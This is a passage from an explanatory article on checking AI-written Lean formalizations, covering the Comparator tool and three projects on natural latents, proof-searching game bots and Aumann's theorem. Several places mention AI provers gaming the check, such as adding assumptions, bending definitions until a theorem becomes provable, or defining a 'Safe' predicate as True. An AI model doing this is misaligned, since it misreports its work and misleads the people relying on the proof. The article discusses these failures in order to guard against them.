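| Accepted errors, ProofNet | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Correct statements flagged, ProofNet | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The result on their own set probably overstates the method's advantage, because the set's 289 incorrect statements include 76 whose errors the numerical or vacuity check had originally found. ProofNet is a fairer test, and the advantage there is smaller.

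The method flagged nearly half of the correct statements in Mei and Douglas's own set, and somebody has to review these false alarms. The checks are strict on purpose, and Mei and Douglas use AI auditors to handle the easy cases. The computing cost is modest, at roughly 30 cents a statement.

In the earlier example, 30% of the statements were defective and 44% of the proved theorems were empty. Even with the ProofNet figures, filtering the statements first with the combined method would reduce that 44% to about 6%, and filtering with GPT-5.5 alone would reduce it to about 10%. Filtering may work less well for theorems about agents, because they often lack a clear source for the semantic check.

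### What Comparator verifies

Comparator, which Lean's developers launched in June 2026, instead checks whether a submitted solution proves the theorem it was given. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file, which contains the definitions and the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. Someone else, perhaps an AI system, submits a solution file with the proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool builds both files in a sandbox, so that malicious code can't tamper with the check, and exports the results. It then compares the two statements and every definition they depend on, checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and runs the proof through the kernel again.

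If all of this succeeds, the solution proves exactly the theorem in the challenge file. Lean's reference manual lists human error in the challenge file among the remaining risks. Comparator can't detect such an error because it compares one formal statement with another, and neither file contains what the author meant. If the challenge file contained `cautious_is_safe`, Comparator would accept the printed proof. It would reject a solution that sensibly changed `Fin 0` to `Fin 1`, because the definitions would no longer match.

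A challenge can also leave a definition for the solver to fill in, which is riskier. In Reservoir's example, the solver should settle the Riemann hypothesis by defining a proposition as `True` or `False` and proving it equivalent to the hypothesis. But the solver can define the proposition as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial, and Comparator accepts the solution. If a challenge about agents left the definition of `Safe` open, a solver could define it as `True`. Reservoir therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a human, for every solution that fills in a definition.

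The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* requires something similar for any theorem that Mathlib doesn't already state: a Lean expert must be able to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. A challenge file makes this check easier by separating the statement from what may be millions of lines of proof. The file is also a good place to state a witness theorem, which says that a nontrivial agent satisfies the hypotheses. Comparator can require proofs of several theorems at once, so an author can accept a solution only if it proves the witness theorem too.

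## How three agent-theory formalizations guarded their statements

Three Lean projects from 2026 prove theorems about agents, or about concepts that different agents might share. AI systems wrote much of the proof in each, and the people involved took different precautions to make sure the theorems meant what they should.

### Natural latents: a second statement written by hand

Suppose two thermometers hang in the same room. Their readings, X and Y, are correlated because both depend on the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the remaining errors in X and Y are independent, and either reading alone gives a good estimate of the temperature. John Wentworth and David Lorell call a variable with these two properties a natural latent. The idea is part of a research programme on natural abstractions, the concepts that different minds could be expected to share.

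A latent V may be stochastic, which means that X and Y don't fully determine it. A deterministic latent F is a function of X and Y. The theorem is that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one whose total error is at most C times as large. In full, for every joint distribution of two finite variables X and Y there is an F such that, for every V,

I(X;Y|F) + H(F|X) + H(F|Y) ≤ C × (I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X)).

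Here I(X;Y|V) is the information, in bits, that X and Y still share once V is known. It is 0 if V explains all the correlation between X and Y. H(F|X) is the uncertainty about F that remains once X is known, and I(V;X|Y) is the information X adds about V once Y is known.

Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved a version with C = 9 until Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step. In 2026, Lorell spent about a month using AI models to formalize the theorem and prove it in Lean, and got C = 1771. He hadn't gone through the proof's internals carefully or published a prose version, but he thought the statement looked right.

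One reader answered that the AI might well have proved something other than what Lorell intended. Another had seen AI models add assumptions to make their job easier. Someone had a team of models check the files, and the models found nothing wrong. That is weak evidence, because a model checking another's work may share its mistakes or, as one commenter suggested, its willingness to cheat.

The best answer came from a researcher who had formalized the conjecture independently, without AI and before Lorell announced his result. A little extra code derived this version from Lorell's, and the researcher ran the solution through Comparator, which checks a proof against a trusted statement. This matters because the statement now proved was written by hand, with no proof to accommodate, which rules out an AI model having bent the definitions until the theorem became provable. Deriving one true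 theorem from another means nothing in itself, and two people could still have made the same mistake.

That risk is fairly small here, because the statement uses standard quantities. Even the default log 0 = 0, which hid an infinite divergence in an earlier example, is harmless. Mutual information compares a joint distribution with the product of its marginals, and any pair of values that can occur together has positive probability under that product. It also helps that the statement gives a specific number, because "every distribution has some constant C" would be a much weaker claim, since one could choose C separately for each distribution.

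A small change to the statement can make it false. One contributor would have preferred a theorem that keeps F's first error no larger than V's and bounds only the other two. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. Let X be a fair coin flip and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong 11% of the time, so that X and Y share about 0.5 bits. Let V reveal X with probability 1% and otherwise reveal nothing. V's first error is then 0.495 bits, and its other two add up to 0.005 bits. A constant F has a first error of 0.5 bits, which is slightly too large. For every other F, the other two errors total at least 0.5 bits, 100 times V's total. This ratio grows without limit as V reveals X less often. When all three errors are added together, V and the constant F both total 0.5 bits, so the example doesn't contradict the original theorem.

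Contributors soon reduced the constant to 698, 517, 96 and finally to below 7, each time with a Lean proof. A computer calculation outside Lean showed that the constant can't be as low as 2. Only the number in the statement changed, so the earlier check of the statement's meaning still applied, but the number needed checking. When Claude Opus 5 rebuilt the files for the bound of 698, it found no `sorry` and only the three standard axioms. It also pointed out that the new bound applied to an auxiliary quantity and that the main theorems still used 1771.

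An extension to more than two variables had a more serious fault, because its theorem was about weak natural latents instead of the intended strong ones. Each variable alone must determine a strong latent, whereas a weak latent only requires that the remaining variables together determine it when any one is left out. The author, who worked mainly with GPT-5.6, had read the formal statements and definitions and was happy with them, but noticed the mistake when someone asked how the theorem measured error.

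With two variables the definitions coincide, since leaving one out leaves only the other, so comparing the extension with the original theorem would not have revealed the difference. The definitions can differ with three variables. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent coin flips, let X₃ record whether they match, and let the latent be the result of both flips. Any two of the variables determine the latent, so it is a perfect weak latent, but each variable alone leaves one bit of uncertainty about it. The author has since proved bounds for weak latents, strong latents and everything in between.

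### Open-source game theory: ten definitions and fixed templates

Duclaux and colleagues also formalized programs that search for proofs about each other. DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", looks for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. CupodBot(k) looks for a proof that its opponent defects against it, and cooperates unless it finds one. In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell left open the question of what happens when the two play each other.

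DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when they play each other, whatever k is. Both programs search for proofs in a system called S, which is Peano arithmetic with two extra constants, one for each action. An extra axiom says that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without settling which is which. Swapping the constants throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping the actions in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, so the two programs take opposite actions against each other. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. S proves only true statements, so if DupocBot cooperated, CupodBot would too, which contradicts their taking opposite actions.

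Much of the work went into making this symmetry exact. Sentences in S are about numbers, so each program is coded as a number. If a sentence referred to DupocBot by that number alone, it would still be about DupocBot after the constants were exchanged, because the number would not change. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program a name that contains the action constants, so exchanging them turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

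A sceptic could object that Duclaux and colleagues designed S to make the argument work. Critch and his colleagues didn't specify a particular proof system, and required only that it extend Peano arithmetic and meet some efficiency conditions. In a system that defined cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, the exchange would turn an axiom into a false statement, and the proof would fail. Duclaux and colleagues therefore present the result as an answer for S. People who know the field would have to judge whether S is a fair version of what Critch and his colleagues had in mind.

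Fixing a system also avoids the risk that no system meets all of a theorem's conditions, which would make the theorem vacuous. One of the original conditions was that S can verify a proof of length n with another proof whose length grows only in proportion to n. The Lean files prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough for the theorem that two copies of DupocBot cooperate when k is large. This step took 96,000 of the project's roughly 159,000 lines.

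Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of those lines over about two months. The authors designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure. The files contain about 11,000 theorems and lemmas, no `sorry`, and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. To trust the results, a reader has to trust an existing library of formal logic and check ten definitions. One definition gives the language and axioms of S, one the length of a proof, and one the meaning of "provable within k symbols". Six specify how to write programs, and the hypotheses they search for, as numbers and sentences. The last is the evaluator, which determines what a program plays. A single file restates all ten, and the compiler checks that they match the originals.

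There are only ten definitions, but they are hard to get right. For instance, a proof that something exists has to name an example, and the definition of proof length counts the symbols in that example. Lean would also have accepted a definition that left those symbols out, but then infinitely many proofs could count as short, and a program's search might never end.

The statements about matches follow a fixed template:

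```lean
theorem outcome_DupocBot_vs_CupodBot :
  OutcomeSpecA .universal (bot DupocBot) (bot CupodBot)
    (some (.D, .C))
```

The word `universal` means the outcome holds for every k, and `eventual` means it holds for all sufficiently large k. An `eventual` theorem may not give a bound on how large k has to be, in which case it doesn't settle what happens at any particular budget k. DupocBot's cooperation with itself is an `eventual` result.

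The template also rules out vacuous truth by requiring the evaluator to return an action for each program, so a match that never finishes would make the statement false. By contrast, a claim of the form "if DupocBot plays anything, it plays D" would be true of a program that never halts. When anyone builds the project, automatic checks confirm that the theorems fit the template and that every pair of programs in the experiments has an entry, either proved or marked as undecided.

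### Outcomes that depend on an open problem

Of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, the Lean files decide 69. The other nine include DupocBot against CupodTrollBot. CupodTrollBot searches all proofs of up to k symbols for one showing that its opponent is literally CupodBot, and cooperates if it finds none. DupocBot is a different program, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot would cooperate too if it could prove that CupodTrollBot does, but that proof would have to show within k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search fails.

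Such a proof doesn't always fit within k symbols. Take a program that searches for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate and S would have proved something false, so the search fails and the program defects. But if S could always prove within k symbols that a failed search of budget k had failed, it could then prove that this program defects, and the search would have succeeded.

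For CupodTrollBot, the answer is related to an open question in logic about how long a proof in S must be to show that S contains no contradiction of up to n symbols. If DupocBot finds its proof for some large k, then S has a proof of about k symbols that rules out contradictions of nearly k symbols. Nobody knows whether consistency proofs that short exist.

Duclaux and colleagues therefore state the outcome as two conditionals for large k. If DupocBot finds the proof, both programs cooperate, and if it doesn't, DupocBot defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates. For any given k, one of these conditionals is vacuous, because DupocBot either finds the proof or doesn't. Either conditional alone might have been vacuous for every large k. Together they cover both cases, though each follows fairly directly from how DupocBot works. The link to short consistency proofs is the harder result.

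When the paper needs a complete table of outcomes, it treats these searches as failures. It labels this a convention, and no theorem depends on it. An axiom that such searches always fail would have given every match a definite outcome, but if the axiom were false, Lean could have proved anything from it.

The project also found a mistake in the 2022 paper, where Critch and his colleagues wrote that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". A conditional is true whenever its condition is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects also yields a proof of this conditional, which makes DIMCID defect. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, S can therefore prove for large k that DIMCID defects, whatever its opponent does.

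The formal result contradicts a published example, and an argument short enough to check by hand shows that the example was wrong. The Lean files also reproduce the 2022 result that two copies of DupocBot cooperate, which is some evidence that the contradiction doesn't come from a mistake in the formal definitions.

An earlier Lean project, A. M. Berns's ModalAgents, covers a simpler version of the theory, from a 2014 paper by Mihály Bárász and colleagues. According to Duclaux and colleagues, its programs can use proofs of any length, so the project needs no definition of proof length and has no evaluator. Having fewer definitions leaves less to misread, but the theorems are about agents with unlimited time to search. Failed searches also remain a difficulty. In the 2014 paper, PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. If the opponent searches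 for proofs, this can require proving that a search in Peano arithmetic fails, which Peano arithmetic can't do without proving its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore makes that check in a stronger system.

### Aumann's theorem: counting the assumptions

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities are equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

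The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* that Scott Kominers of Harvard and a group at the company Axiom Math have formalized the theorem's proof in Lean. For two theorems, the project's page, Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree*, keeps what the team gave the company's prover separate from what the prover returned, so a reader can see what the prover was asked to do. People then cleaned up the formalization of Aumann's theorem by hand. For the other theorem, which replaces knowledge with belief of at least a given probability p, the project's final folder contains a copy of the prover's output.

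The title of the accompanying paper calls the exercise "assumption accounting". Lean suits this because a proof can use only what its statement, definitions and axioms supply. Going through the proof helps identify the assumptions to count.

In the standard model, each person's information divides the possible states of the world into cells, and the person knows only which cell contains the true state. Let C be the smallest set that contains the true state and is a union of cells for both people. A fact is common knowledge if it holds throughout C. Suppose the first person's probability for an event E is q₁ in each of their cells inside C, and the second person's is q₂ in each of theirs. Averaging over the first person's cells gives q₁ as their probability of E given C, and averaging over the second person's cells gives q₂ as theirs. If they share a prior, they assign E the same probability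 given C, so q₁ = q₂.

The theorem isn't vacuous. For example, suppose there are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and E is the event {1, 4}. One person can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4}, and the other can tell {1, 3} from {2, 4}. Both always give E a probability of ½, and this is common knowledge, although together they could work out whether E is true.

Michael Frank Martin, a reader of Aaronson's blog, thought the novelty of the Lean version was that it needs less than a common prior. The two priors only have to agree on one number, the probability of E given C. Aaronson had asked what the formalization taught us, since people have known for half a century that the theorem needs a common prior. The following calculation bears on their exchange:

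```lean
import Mathlib

theorem agree_iff (c₁ c₂ e₁ e₂ q₁ q₂ : ℝ)
    (h₁ : e₁ = q₁ * c₁) (h₂ : e₂ = q₂ * c₂)
    (pos₁ : c₁ ≠ 0) (pos₂ : c₂ ≠ 0) :
    q₁ = q₂ ↔ e₁ / c₁ = e₂ / c₂ := by
  rw [h₁, h₂, mul_div_cancel_right₀ _ pos₁,
    mul_div_cancel_right₀ _ pos₂]
```

Here c₁ and c₂ are the probabilities that the two priors assign to C, and e₁ and e₂ are the probabilities they assign to E and C both occurring. The hypotheses h₁ and h₂ are the results of the averaging step. The theorem is that the two people agree if and only if their priors agree on the probability of E given C.

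Martin is right that the proof doesn't need a full common prior, but the weaker assumption is equivalent to the conclusion. The weaker version is useful for showing where the common prior enters the proof. It is less informative about agents than Aumann's theorem, because one can assume that two people share a prior before knowing which event they will discuss or what they have learned.

### What the accounting can miss

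One way to do the accounting is to delete each assumption in turn and check whether the theorem still holds, but default values can distort the result. The usual proof requires C to have positive probability because it divides by that probability. Suppose a Lean version defines each person's current probability by division. If C has probability 0, so does every cell inside it, and both people's probabilities are 0/0, which Lean evaluates to 0. The two probabilities are equal, so the theorem still holds without the assumption, and the accounting would wrongly list the assumption as unnecessary.

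Definitions can also contain assumptions that never appear as hypotheses. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his summary of the theorem omits. One is common knowledge of which prior the two people share. Another is common knowledge that both update on it by conditionalization, the standard rule. A third is common knowledge that anyone who knows something knows that they know it.

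This last principle holds automatically when information takes the form of cells. If a fact holds throughout my cell, I know it at every state in the cell, so I also know that I know it. A Lean author who starts from cells therefore has no such hypothesis to delete. To make the assumption explicit, the author would have to start from a more general notion of knowledge and add the principle.

Lichtenberg (2026), in the news article *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years*, writes that the theorem was never mathematically proven until Axiom Math tackled it. That is misleading, because the argument above is short and correct once its assumptions are in place. Kominers more modestly said the proof was "implicitly relying on more than people realized", and when he told colleagues about the gap, they replied that it made sense and that Aumann knew it. The article doesn't identify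 the implicit assumption, and the 2015 paper shows that philosophers had already examined several of the proof's assumptions without Lean.

### Which risks remain for a reader

The three projects differ most in what they leave for a person to judge:

| | Natural latents | DupocBot and CupodBot | Aumann's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main precaution | A second statement, written by hand | Ten definitions, fixed templates and explicit open cases | Prover inputs kept, main theorem cleaned by hand |
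| What it helps prevent | An AI model changing the statement to suit its proof | Matches that are missing, never finish or rest on a hidden assumption | Confusion between what people asked for and what the prover returned |
| What a reader still judges | Whether the errors measure the right thing | Whether S and the evaluator model the intended programs | Which assumptions the definitions contain |

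A handwritten second statement is the strongest of these precautions, but the work it takes depends on the theorem. The one for natural latents required a few standard quantities from information theory, while one for DupocBot would require redefining a proof system, a measure of proof length and an encoding of programs. Testing the existing definitions on simple matches takes much less work. For example, DupocBot should defect against a program that always defects, and it does. Passing such tests doesn't show that S is the right system, since many different systems would pass them.

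A project can also check its axioms automatically, as Duclaux and colleagues do by including a census of axioms in their build. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* does something similar for another result in game theory. Its tests cover all 56 declarations and fail if a later edit makes their axioms differ from the expected list. Such checks protect a project that AI agents keep rewriting, but they wouldn't have caught the mix-up between weak and strong latents, which changed no axioms.

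That mistake also got past its author's reading of the definitions and came to light when someone else asked a question. Definitions with more users get more such questions. Kominers and Axiom Math plan to bring in users through EconLib, a public Lean library of economic theory that, Lichtenberg reports, other economists will be able to use and extend.
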